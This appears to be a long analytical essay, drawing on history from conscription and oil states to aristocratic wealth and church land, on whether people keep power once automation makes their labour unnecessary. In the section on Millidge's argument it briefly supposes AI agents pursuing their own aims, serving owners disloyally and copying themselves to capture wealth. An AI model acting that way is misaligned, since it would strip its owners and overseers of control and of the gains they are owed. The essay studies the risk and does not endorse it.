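Britain and Italy fit well with the idea that men won the vote in return for military service. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote to men under 30 who had served in the army and would not otherwise have qualified. Japan and Russia, though, drafted men for decades before giving them an equal vote, and Russia granted it only after a revolution. In France the vote came first by more than half a century.

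A government can reward soldiers with something other than votes. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity so that people would agree to fight (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). A government can also force people to serve. Napoleon conscripted tens of thousands of civilians every year, and many dodged the draft, according to *Drafting the Great Army*. Landlords faced much the same choice between concession and coercion after the plague.

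### Schools before democracy

Primary schooling looks like something ordinary people won with the vote. It is expensive, the rich pay much of the cost, and poor families benefit. Many political scientists have argued that it spread because democracies respond to poor voters.

Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, compared the timing of primary schooling and democratisation using data that cover 109 countries and 200 years. On average, central governments began to regulate primary schools about a century before their country first became a democracy. Ten years before that transition, over two-thirds of primary-age children were already at school. Becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment on average. It raised enrolment where most people had lacked access to a school, but only about a quarter of the countries that democratised were in that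 position.

Rulers had their own reasons to build schools. Frederick II of Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, and France passed its first law on primary education in 1833, under a king. Officials in both countries called the main purpose "moral education", meaning such things as loyalty to the sovereign and a willingness to pay taxes and fight. They showed little interest in training skilled workers. In a follow-up study, *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan argues that elites turned to mass schooling after mass violence, when they began to doubt that repression and concessions would be enough to keep order.

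That complicates the theory of democracy as a concession. An elite that fears the poor can try to change what they want, as well as paying them, fighting them or giving them the vote. Motives varied, and Paglayan notes that some autocrats built schools to help industry or redistribute income. Whatever the motive, people's usefulness to governments as taxpayers and soldiers led to schooling for their children long before it led to votes for the parents.

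### Would democracy outlast the need for labour?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) whether the spread of democracy depends on economic conditions that automation would end. He points out that states have existed for about five thousand years, and that dictatorship was normal for nearly all of that time. Democracy went from very rare to common over the past two hundred years or so. Other trends that lasted a couple of centuries have reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece and the witch-hunts of early modern Europe.

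His economic argument builds on Acemoglu and Robinson. Industry made elites less afraid of democracy, because voters can divide up a large estate much more easily than a car factory, and because factory owners benefit from some of what voters ask for, such as schools. It also made elites more afraid of refusing it, because workers lived close together in cities, armies needed conscripts, and a strike at one firm could halt work at many others.

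Full automation, in which machines do every valuable task more cheaply than people, would undo much of this. Strikes and resistance to the draft would achieve nothing. If machines could also suppress protests better than human police, revolt would be much less of a threat. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because many voters would live on welfare and might demand radical redistribution, and because educating those voters would no longer make anyone else richer. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation in which democracy happens to grow well. Assuming that people still exist and govern themselves a thousand years from now, he first estimated an 80% chance that a much smaller share of them will live in democracies than today, and later lowered it to 65%.

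Some of the history fits this explanation. In GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix, a political scientist, shows that income inequality in the United States, Britain and Japan was high in the nineteenth century, fell sharply in the first half of the twentieth and has grown since about 1970 or 1980. He attributes all three periods to technology's effect on the labour market. But all three countries have remained democracies through four decades of growing inequality, so a moderate fall in workers' bargaining power is evidently not enough to end democracy.

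Garfinkel's argument from long-run history is the weaker half of his case, because it depends so much on what one counts. Democracy is rare among all states in history but common among industrialised ones, and some anthropologists think that most people before farming lived in bands without rulers. We also can't tell from two centuries of data whether democracy will fade, as witch-hunting did, or last, as Christianity has for two thousand years. Garfinkel nevertheless relies on this argument most. He calls the rarity of democracy in history the main reason for his prediction, and he warns that theories about the causes of democracy are very hard to confirm.

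A stronger reply is that elites may have their own reasons to want democracy. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that people with new wealth but little political power support elections because they fear a ruler who could seize their wealth more than they fear poor voters. The owners of automated companies could be in that position. Their support would protect some form of elected government even if labour were no longer needed. It is much less clear that it would protect everyone's vote, since the owners could be content with a parliament that represented only people like themselves, as many Whigs were in 1832.

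Great wealth might also make elites more generous, since, as Garfinkel concedes, losing half of an enormous economy matters less to those who own it. He also suggests that automation could make democratic institutions harder to overthrow, for instance if machines counted the votes and enforced the law. The same machines could make a dictatorship permanent, so a lot would depend on who was in power when they were introduced. People nobody needs may still be able to disrupt things that others care about.

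The strongest objection to Garfinkel's prediction is that keeping a democracy is easier than creating one. Once people can vote, they form parties and associations, officers learn to obey elected governments, and anybody who wants to take power has to defeat all of these together. Aidt and Leon-Ablan's *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* provides some evidence of this from England and Wales in 1832. It found that petitioning rose in places that gained representation, partly because civil society there became better organised, and that losing representation had the opposite effect. Garfinkel doubts that such habits would last for centuries after the conditions behind them had gone. No fully automated democracy has existed yet, but some governments already live on oil money and need little work from their citizens.

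## What happens to citizens when the state does not need their work?

A rentier state lives mainly on income from resources such as oil, not on taxing its citizens' work. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, traces the term's modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy wrote about states that receive large payments directly from foreign people, companies or governments. Oil was the clearest case because pumping it had so little to do with the rest of the economy. He remarked briefly at the end that such a government could grow without taxing its citizens, which left it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers turned this into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

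### Three ways oil money can weaken citizens

Mahdavy's remark contains three mechanisms, and any of them could work without the others.

The best-known explanation concerns taxation. A government that needs taxes has to persuade or force people to pay, and they can ask for something in return, such as a parliament that controls spending. A government with oil money does not need this bargain. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. He also cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that Middle Eastern taxpayers had ever asked for a say in government. According to Waterbury, heavy taxes had caused revolts there but no pressure for democracy.

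A ruler can also use oil money to provide government jobs, cheap fuel and free hospitals, so that fewer people want to oppose him. He can use it to pay police and soldiers too, in which case people want change as much as they would elsewhere, but asking for it is more dangerous.

A government that buys off its opponents may have comfortable citizens, while one that relies on force can leave its citizens poor. Both would get the same low score for democracy, so measuring only democracy does not show this difference.

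### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those with larger fuel exports, relative to their economies, scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He allowed for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Ross argues that this is because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly, which fits the idea that citizens have more power when production depends on their work.

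He was less successful at showing how oil does its damage. Oil's estimated effect fell by 17% after accounting for how much revenue came from taxes, by 7% after accounting for government spending, and by 6% after accounting for military spending. These rough measures left most of the effect unexplained.

Comparisons between countries also make it hard to isolate oil's effect, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many other ways. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross mentioned in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for all fixed differences between countries.

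*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) mainly tracked countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, more resource income went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical models of 163 countries also showed no harmful effect on democracy.

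Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of it came from years when governments received little oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Then governments renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil money helps dictators, the effect should appear only after this shift.

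| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

"With oil" means at least $100 of oil income per person per year. For countries above $500, the chance in the later period was only 0.74%. The chance for countries with oil hardly changes between the two periods, whereas the chance for countries without oil more than doubles. Oil seems to have let governments survive a wave of democratisation that ended other dictatorships. That would also explain why Haber and Menaldo found so little effect when they compared oil countries with their own past.

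The size of the effect is uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They also admit that they can't prove the nationalisations were responsible.

Smith and Waldner think any resource curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, but both became democracies. Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics, because researchers can count only the states that survived, and that the effect disappears once they correct for this.

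*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) provides a better test than earlier work. It covers 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, so the comparison with the general trend among the 36 is more informative. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 above that trend, and about 13 points above it in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests became more common and elections became more competitive, much as the theory predicts. But these countries were still far less democratic than those without oil.

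*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compares municipalities within Brazil rather than countries. Brazil divides royalties from offshore oil among its municipalities by a formula based on coastline, population and the oil price, none of which a mayor can influence. Across roughly 950 municipalities, the money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where the institutions that should check them were weak. There, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. This is strong evidence that politicians buy support with oil money, although it comes from towns in a democracy, whose mayors do not command armed forces.

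Together, the studies make it likely that oil money has helped existing dictatorships last since the 1970s, but they give much less reason to think that it destroys established democracies. Andersen and Ross themselves cite studies that find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Guyana, a new and very large producer, is an early example. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed its politics.

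### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of an oil-rich country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy, dating from 1905, with honest officials and working courts, when it discovered oil. It saved much of the oil revenue in a state fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

The Norwegian state never stopped needing its citizens' work. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians pay high taxes on their work. Norway is therefore evidence that a good democracy can cope with a large extra income, but not that democracy would survive if citizens' work brought the state almost no revenue.

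Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both had oil and gas income of just over $8,000 per person in 1995–2014, were very poor in the 1970s, and were ruled by one man for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there remained extremely poor while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

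The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think that rulers with oil keep the money for themselves unless they fear losing power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in Dhofar province, so he had good reason to win people over. On this account, Omanis got hospitals because they were a threat to his rule, which is also how Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elites granted the vote. The rebellion ended in 1976, but public services kept improving for decades, though this may be because Qaboos feared another revolt.

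*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, incorrectly states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income economies, which at present means an average income of more than about $14,000 a year. An average can hide a great deal of poverty, but if most Omani families were destitute, far more than nine in every 1,000 of their children would die.

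The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela. A survey by the Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas found about three quarters of the population in extreme poverty in 2021 and about half in 2022. But Venezuela's oil production had collapsed by then. Its people became destitute as the state lost its oil income, so their poverty is weak evidence that a state rich in oil money neglects its citizens.

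### Who does the work in the Gulf

Most citizens of the Gulf monarchies live well, although their economies need little of their labour. Many have government jobs, and the state pays for their schools and hospitals. They have little say in how the state uses the oil money, which makes them a real-world example of relative disempowerment.

Foreigners do much of the work in the Gulf states. They make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and about two in five in Saudi Arabia. They build the towers, drive the taxis and staff the hospitals, and these countries could not function without them. Yet they can't vote and have almost no chance of becoming citizens. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Some governments have relaxed the rules, but a worker who organises a strike still risks deportation.

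The weak position of migrant workers in the Gulf is a serious problem for the idea that being needed brings power. The Gulf needs these workers as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them with somebody from a much poorer country. The workers find it hard to act together and often can't easily move to a rival employer. Peasants in eastern Europe were in a similar position after the plague.

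Most citizens are not needed as workers, but they belong to the political community, and rulers would rather have them content than angry. Their situation shows that a population can live comfortably for decades on income it does not earn, which is encouraging for anyone who expects machines to take over most work. But these citizens depend on rulers they can't remove.

### The "intelligence curse"

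*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this theory to income from AI. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that relies on taxing work collects more when its citizens are healthy and well educated, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts.

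If AI systems did the work, the state would get its money from the companies that own or use them, and schools would no longer pay for themselves. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine would take it as a warning if government revenue began to look more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, with AI companies in the place of oil. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue.

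Drago and Laine answer two objections. The first is that people will always want human teachers. They reply that this does not help if parents have no income and the state has no reason to fund schools. The second is that companies need customers. They reply that states and very rich people have aims of their own, such as weapons or a colony on Mars, and that firms could sell to them and to one another as ordinary buyers dropped out.

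The argument about schools is weaker than it looks, because governments evidently have other reasons to spend money on people. Prussia and France built schools mainly to secure obedience, and the Gulf monarchies pay for schools although they tax their citizens' work very little. Voters can also demand schools that bring the treasury no return, and Drago and Laine accept that avoiding the intelligence curse probably requires democracy. Much of their case therefore depends on whether elections would keep working.

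*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, uses the Democratic Republic of Congo to show that a country can have $24 trillion of minerals and a very poor population. But those minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the state nothing, and the country has been through long wars. When Drago and Laine posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. They replied by quoting Terry Lynn Karl and others on how a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions. The quoted passages make that mechanism more plausible, but they do not separate the effect of minerals from the effect of war.

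### How far AI resembles oil

Kulveit and colleagues also cite rentier states as a precedent for governments funded by AI profits. The precedent is imperfect, and in some respects it may understate the danger.

Even the richest oil state needs people to guard and run it. Iran had enormous oil revenues and a large army in 1978. Then oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's exports. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the Shah's government fell. A state with automated oilfields and automated weapons would not have faced either problem. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects highly capable AI and robots to break the link between a country's military power and the size of its population. He thinks elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme.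 Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance could detect nearly every threat to a ruler early. If so, rulers would also lose the fear that may have led Oman to build hospitals.

Oil states sell to countries that depend on human work, and their skilled citizens can leave and find jobs in those countries. Foreign governments that answer to voters sometimes press oil monarchies over their treatment of workers. Full automation would affect every country, so people might have nowhere to go where their work was still worth something.

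When oil runs out or its price falls, governments need their citizens again. The 36 countries with declining oil production became more democratic when their output fell. Unlike oil production, income from AI has no obvious peak.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Most of the evidence for a curse comes from countries that were already dictatorships, but many of the countries likely to earn most from AI are old democracies. Ross estimated that the same new oilfield would do about six times as much damage to democracy in a country with an average income of $800 as in one with $8,000.

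Who receives the money first also matters. The effect of oil appeared only after governments had taken the profits from private companies. AI income currently goes to private companies, and a government that wants a share has to tax them. In Ross's data, taxes on company profits were grouped with taxes on wages and sales, and countries that relied more on these taxes were more democratic. His results therefore don't necessarily apply to a state that depends on taxing AI firms. Such a state would still have to bargain with taxpayers, but those taxpayers would be the owners of a few very large companies. Ordinary citizens would gain from the bargain only if the owners wanted the same protections for everyone.

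## Do the owners of old wealth keep power when the economy changes?

Citizens who owned the machines in an automated economy could live on the profits, much as landlords live on rent. Unlike citizens of the Gulf monarchies, they would not depend on a ruler's generosity. Europe's landed aristocracy is the best-known test of whether such a class keeps its position. In 1750 aristocrats owned much of the land, then the main form of wealth, and dominated most governments. Over the next two centuries industry created other kinds of wealth, and many of the owners came from outside the aristocracy.

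### Britain's landowners after 1700

The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's national capital in 1700 and less than 2% in 2010, according to Toche's summary in *The Metamorphoses of Capital*.

For a long time land lost importance only because other wealth grew faster, and landowners as a group still grew richer. Excluding farm buildings, the value of British land rose about 60%, from about £850 million in 1800 to £1,370 million in 1870. National wealth more than tripled over the same period, so land's share of it fell from just over half to just under a quarter.

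From the late 1870s, landowners lost in absolute terms too. Railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and Parliament did not restore the tariff on imported corn that it had abolished in 1846. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm income fell steeply over the next fifteen or twenty years, in some cases by half. By the early twentieth century, farmland prices had dropped by almost two-thirds. According to Toche, Britain's foreign investments were worth six times as much as its farmland in 1914.

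Death duties added to the pressure. A new estate duty in 1894 had a top rate of 8%, on estates worth over £1 million. The top rate rose to 40% just after the First World War and 80% by about 1950. By one much-quoted estimate, a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1917 and 1921, and many of the buyers were tenants who already farmed it.

In 1909 Britain's House of Lords, where nearly all the members were hereditary peers, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government fought two elections over the dispute and threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which ended their power to block tax and spending bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years.

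### Would owning today's capital keep people in charge?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, takes this history as a warning. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocracy owned the main capital of the time and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment in canals, factories and railways. If owning capital were enough to keep power, he argues, the aristocracy should have come out stronger than ever, but it lost its dominance within one or two centuries. He expects human owners to lose theirs too in a competitive AI economy, even if they start with all the capital and nobody uses violence. He thinks people might still live better than today's billionaires while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, which would be an extreme case of relative disempowerment.

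Some of his reasons concern how small losses of share compound and how little control owners have over managers. The others concern investment, and the aristocracy is a more direct test of those.

Land was a familiar asset with a predictable yield. Mills and railways were riskier, but they paid more and could expand much further, so manufacturers who began with little overtook families who had owned estates for centuries. Millidge thinks the equivalent of mills and railways in an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems themselves, or something nobody can yet predict. To keep their power, owners of the old capital would have to recognise the new kind and switch to it in time.

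Some aristocrats did invest in the industrial economy. The Duke of Bridgewater paid for a canal from his coal mines to Manchester, which opened in 1761, and the Marquesses of Bute built docks at Cardiff. A LessWrong commenter on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion.

Probate records, which give the value of what a person leaves at death, provide good evidence on this question in Britain. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses the records of 3,074 hereditary peers. The average estate was £11.9 million in 2018 prices, and the median peer was a millionaire throughout the period. The agricultural depression had no visible effect on these fortunes, but the average dropped by nearly £10 million for peers who inherited their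 titles from 1920 on, just after the top rate of inheritance tax had doubled. Other rich families also lost ground, as the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest 1% fell from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

These figures leave out land in family settlements, which covered most of the great estates. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' fortunes and farmland prices, and infer that peers had already moved much of their money out of land. But the missing land could explain part of that result. The peerage also kept admitting new members. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier study from the same project, found that rich businessmen with new titles had masked a decline among the peers between the wars.

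The British peerage was also tiny, with 168 English peers and 154 Scottish ones in 1707, whereas eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles. Most of those nobles' descendants do not live on rents, and the Russian nobility lost all its estates after 1917. Counting only the families that are still rich therefore overestimates how secure the nobility was.

British peers stayed rich, but The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that their average wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million later on, in today's money, while the country as a whole grew much richer. Old owners can move into new kinds of capital, but the peers who did so still lost most of their lead over everyone else.

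Investors who can't tell which new industry will succeed have no way to own a little of each. An index fund holds shares in many companies on a stock exchange, but Millidge argues that in an economic revolution most of the growth goes to new companies, which are not in any index. Nobody today can buy a share of every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. Some of the most profitable businesses also need very little outside money. A nineteenth-century manufacturer could borrow enough for one mill and pay for the next out of its profits, so outsiders might never get a chance to buy in.

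Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that people would not need an index because they could have AI systems invest for them, much as some investors use venture capitalists now. He thinks this would fail only if the AI advisers were badly disloyal. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that good advice does not help people who are not allowed to act on it. Most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. US rules have generally reserved shares in private companies for people with more than $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000.

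Duvenaud's example is becoming outdated, because Anthropic's amended S-1 filing of November 2026 is a step towards selling shares to the public. But by the time a company goes public, its early investors have often already benefited from much of its growth.

Another commenter objected that these rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, since a person can become rich enough to qualify but an AI agent cannot legally own shares at all. Duvenaud suggested that AI systems inside the most successful companies could copy themselves and build on their advantage very quickly. The commenter didn't see why they would build on it faster than people with the same access and their own AI advisers.

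That reply seems right. If only some people are allowed to invest in the best companies, wealth will concentrate among them. Most people could then lose their share of wealth even if humanity as a whole kept its share.

**When an asset gains a new use, most of the new value can go to the people who understand that use.** Suppose a plot of farmland brings in £40 a year in rent. Everyone knows what the plot can grow, so the landowner can charge nearly all that a tenant can afford. Then a manufacturer wants it for a cotton mill that will earn £1,000 a year before rent. If the landowner knew this, and no one else had a suitable site, he could ask for £900. But he knows nothing about cotton, and his neighbours also have riverside land suitable for a mill, so he gladly accepts £60. The manufacturer keeps £940 and can put it towards a second mill.

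In Millidge's argument, independent AI agents take the manufacturer's place. Human owners could stop wealth from passing to these agents only if they acted as a monopoly and knew what their capital was worth to every user, which they would not know in a fast-changing economy.

Owners can use contracts to share in gains they can't foresee. British landowners charged mining companies a royalty on each ton of coal. Aristocratic families in London rented out building land on long leases, and when a lease ran out, the family got the houses as well as the land. Contracts like these let owners keep more of the gains, although the mining company or builder still has to earn enough to make the project worthwhile.

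Loyal AI systems would further reduce the old owners' disadvantage in understanding the new economy. One commenter on Millidge's essay imagined an Industrial Revolution in which the aristocracy's share of the industrialists and workers matched its share of the capital, and these people were all devoted to making aristocrats richer. The aristocrats could then have relied on people who understood the cotton industry. If AI systems served their owners that faithfully, the owners would know as much about the new economy as anyone else. Much of Millidge's case therefore depends on AI systems pursuing aims of their own, or serving their owners less well than independent agents serve themselves.

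The agents would also need a legal right to keep what they earned. Even with that right, Davidson thinks they might save very little, because agents are so easy to make that competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on. Duvenaud replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition reduces their profits too. Some companies still earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepts that agents' pay probably wouldn't fall all the way to their running costs, but he expects it to come close.

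The history of the aristocracy can't settle this part of the dispute, because the value that landowners lost went to other people, who could own property and pass it on to their children.

### Families after great shocks

Other evidence comes from families whose wealth came under much more direct attack. Many of them recovered, at least in part.

Clark and Cummins (2014) used rare surnames to follow English families from 1858 to 2012. Someone with a rare surname is probably related to earlier bearers of it, so researchers can compare the wealth of one generation with the next without tracing every birth. Families' wealth was still correlated five generations apart. They estimate an underlying elasticity of wealth between generations of 0.70 to 0.75, so if one family is 10% richer than another, its children will be about 7% richer on average. Two world wars and very high death duties made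 little difference to this figure.

The table shows what such an elasticity implies for a family that starts with 100 times the average wealth, with a lower elasticity for comparison.

| Elasticity | Children | Great-grandchildren | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times the average | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.725 | 28 times the average | 5.8 times | 2.5 times |

A family's advantage can last 150 years even as its fortune shrinks from dominant to comfortable. Critics of using surnames to trace inherited advantage say that people who share a name may also share a region or a religion, which would make inheritance within families look stronger than it is.

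The American Civil War destroyed the wealth that white Southerners held in slaves. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those who had held more were much poorer by 1870. By 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other households, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. The researchers think that marriage and connections to other elite families helped more than inherited business skills did. The planters had also kept most of their land. Politics may have helped as well, since by 1877 white Southerners who opposed racial equality had regained control of every state government in the former Confederacy.

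China's Communists took landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution they closed schools and universities and persecuted people from landlord families. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that these campaigns made the population much more equal for a time. Yet people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn 16% more than others and have about 11% more years of schooling. The researchers found signs that families had passed on skills and values, and that networks of relatives had survived.

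An income 16% above other people's is an advantage, but a much smaller one than landlords had. The way these families recovered also suggests that human owners may not be able to do the same after a shock in an automated economy. The Chinese grandchildren benefited from schooling and attitudes that employers pay for, and those would be worth little if employers no longer needed people. Family connections might keep their value for longer, if those contacts still had something to offer.

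### Wealth without rule

British peers kept their fortunes but lost control of government. They lost their veto in 1911, when their average wealth was close to its peak. Their fortunes shrank badly in the middle of the century and began to recover in the 1980s, when the estates they left regained their Victorian value after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. The recovery brought them no political power. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of the 750 hereditary peers from the House of Lords, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. The 1999 act let up to 92 of them stay, but an act ending this exception received royal assent on 18 March 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. A compromise allows some of them to return as life peers.

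The order of events does not fit well with the idea that peers lost power because they had lost their wealth. If anything, their loss of power contributed to their loss of wealth, because once the Lords could no longer block a budget, they could not stop the government from doubling the top rate of death duty in 1919. Harrington might answer that the balance of property had already stopped supporting the veto, since land's share of national wealth had been falling for a century. Both accounts are plausible, but Harrington's does not explain why the change came in 1911 and not decades earlier. Wider voting rights and new political parties had a more immediate effect.

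Bond and Morton suggest that diversification helped make the change peaceful. British peers whose income came from shares and city property could keep their way of life after losing control of Parliament. The Junkers, the landowners of eastern Prussia, depended much more on grain. They fought hard to keep their strong hold on the German state and the tariffs it had put on imported grain from 1879. In 1945 the Soviet occupation authorities and their German allies seized every estate of more than 100 hectares in eastern Germany without compensation.

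What happens to the old owners also depends on who takes power. The industrialists and professionals who gained power in Britain owned property themselves, so they had reason to tax inherited wealth but not to abolish private ownership. The Russian and Chinese revolutionaries had no such stake in private ownership. To keep their property, people who gave up control of government to AI systems, or to the few people who ran them, would need those successors to have their own interest in protecting it.

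Duvenaud also noted that the peers, unlike people in an automated economy, could work if they lost their wealth. Those whose estates failed could become company directors or lawyers, and some did. Today someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work too, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody needed human work, people whose property the state failed to protect would be like that pensioner, with nothing to fall back on.

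## What happened when churches, companies and foundations accumulated property?

A family estate was at risk every time its owner died, because the heir might be a child or a gambler, or might have to sell land to pay death duties. Monasteries, endowments and companies have no heirs and can keep what they acquire for centuries. Rulers have fought over the property of such owners since the Middle Ages.

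### Church land in England

The medieval Church grew rich largely through gifts. Landowners gave land to monasteries in return for prayers for their souls, and Church law stopped the monks from selling it, so monasteries kept most of the land they received. In 1530 England and Wales had about 825 monasteries. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together owned about a third of all land, though some estimates are nearer a quarter. Bishops and abbots also held around half the seats in the House of Lords.

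When a tenant gave land to the Church, his lord lost income. When an ordinary tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir. If the heir was a child, the lord ran the estate and kept the profits until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he took the land back. A monastery never died, so its lord lost this income permanently. Lawyers called such ownership "mortmain", or "dead hand".

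Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned all transfers of land into mortmain, meaning ownership by institutions such as monasteries. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* translates the king's complaint that he was losing services meant "for the defence of the realm". He left enforcement to the lords, who could keep any land they seized. If a monastery acquired land illegally, the immediate lord had a year to seize it. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king. A second statute, in 1290, let free tenants sell their land, but a clause translated by the Ames Foundation banned any sale that would bring land into mortmain "by any scheming or contriving".

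Religious houses had avoided an earlier ban on acquiring land by taking leases of up to a thousand years. After the ban of 1279 they turned to staged lawsuits, in which a monastery claimed that a donor's land had always belonged to it, the donor offered no defence, and the court awarded the monastery the land. In 1285 Parliament required a jury to check such claims. Donors then began giving land to friends, who held it on the monastery's behalf, until Parliament stopped this in 1391. The modern English trust developed from this practice of holding land on another's behalf.

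Kings also undermined their own ban by selling exemptions from it. *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2004) dates the first royal licence to within six months of the statute, and describes a bureaucracy that came to control even transfers between church owners. The law gave the Crown a say in the Church's growth and a new source of fees, but did not take away any property the Church already had.

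Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church in 1534, had its income surveyed the following year, and between 1536 and 1540 obtained acts of Parliament that gave him the property of every monastery. He sold most of the land before he died in 1547, largely to pay for wars. The sales made the change almost impossible to reverse, because thousands of landowners now had a reason to defend it. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary restored the pope's authority in 1554, the buyers kept their land. Parliament suspended the mortmain laws, which restricted transfers of land to the Church and other corporations, for twenty years so that the buyers could give it back, but few did. Parliament repealed the last of those laws in 1960.

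Heldring and colleagues looked for long-term effects by comparing parishes within the same county. In 1831, the share of men working in farming was 2.5 percentage points lower in parishes where monasteries had owned property, and the share in industry was 1.6 points higher. The researchers allowed for each parish's size and its income in 1525, but they acknowledge they can't rule out other causes, since monasteries did not acquire land at random.

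The proposed explanation begins with the Black Death, after which many tenants on other estates used the shortage of labour to win a permanent right to farm at a fixed rent. The Church resisted such concessions more stubbornly, so whoever bought its land could set new terms. If that is right, the largest non-human landlord in England conceded less to its workers than human landlords did, although there is no evidence that it did so because it was a permanent institution.

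### The Islamic waqf

Under classical Islamic law, a Muslim could turn land or buildings into a permanent endowment, called a waqf, and use the rents to pay for a service such as a school, a fountain or a hospital. A caretaker, supervised by a judge, ran it according to the founder's deed. The waqf was not a legal person, so the caretaker went to court in his own name. But no living person owned the property, and in principle nobody could sell or inherit it.

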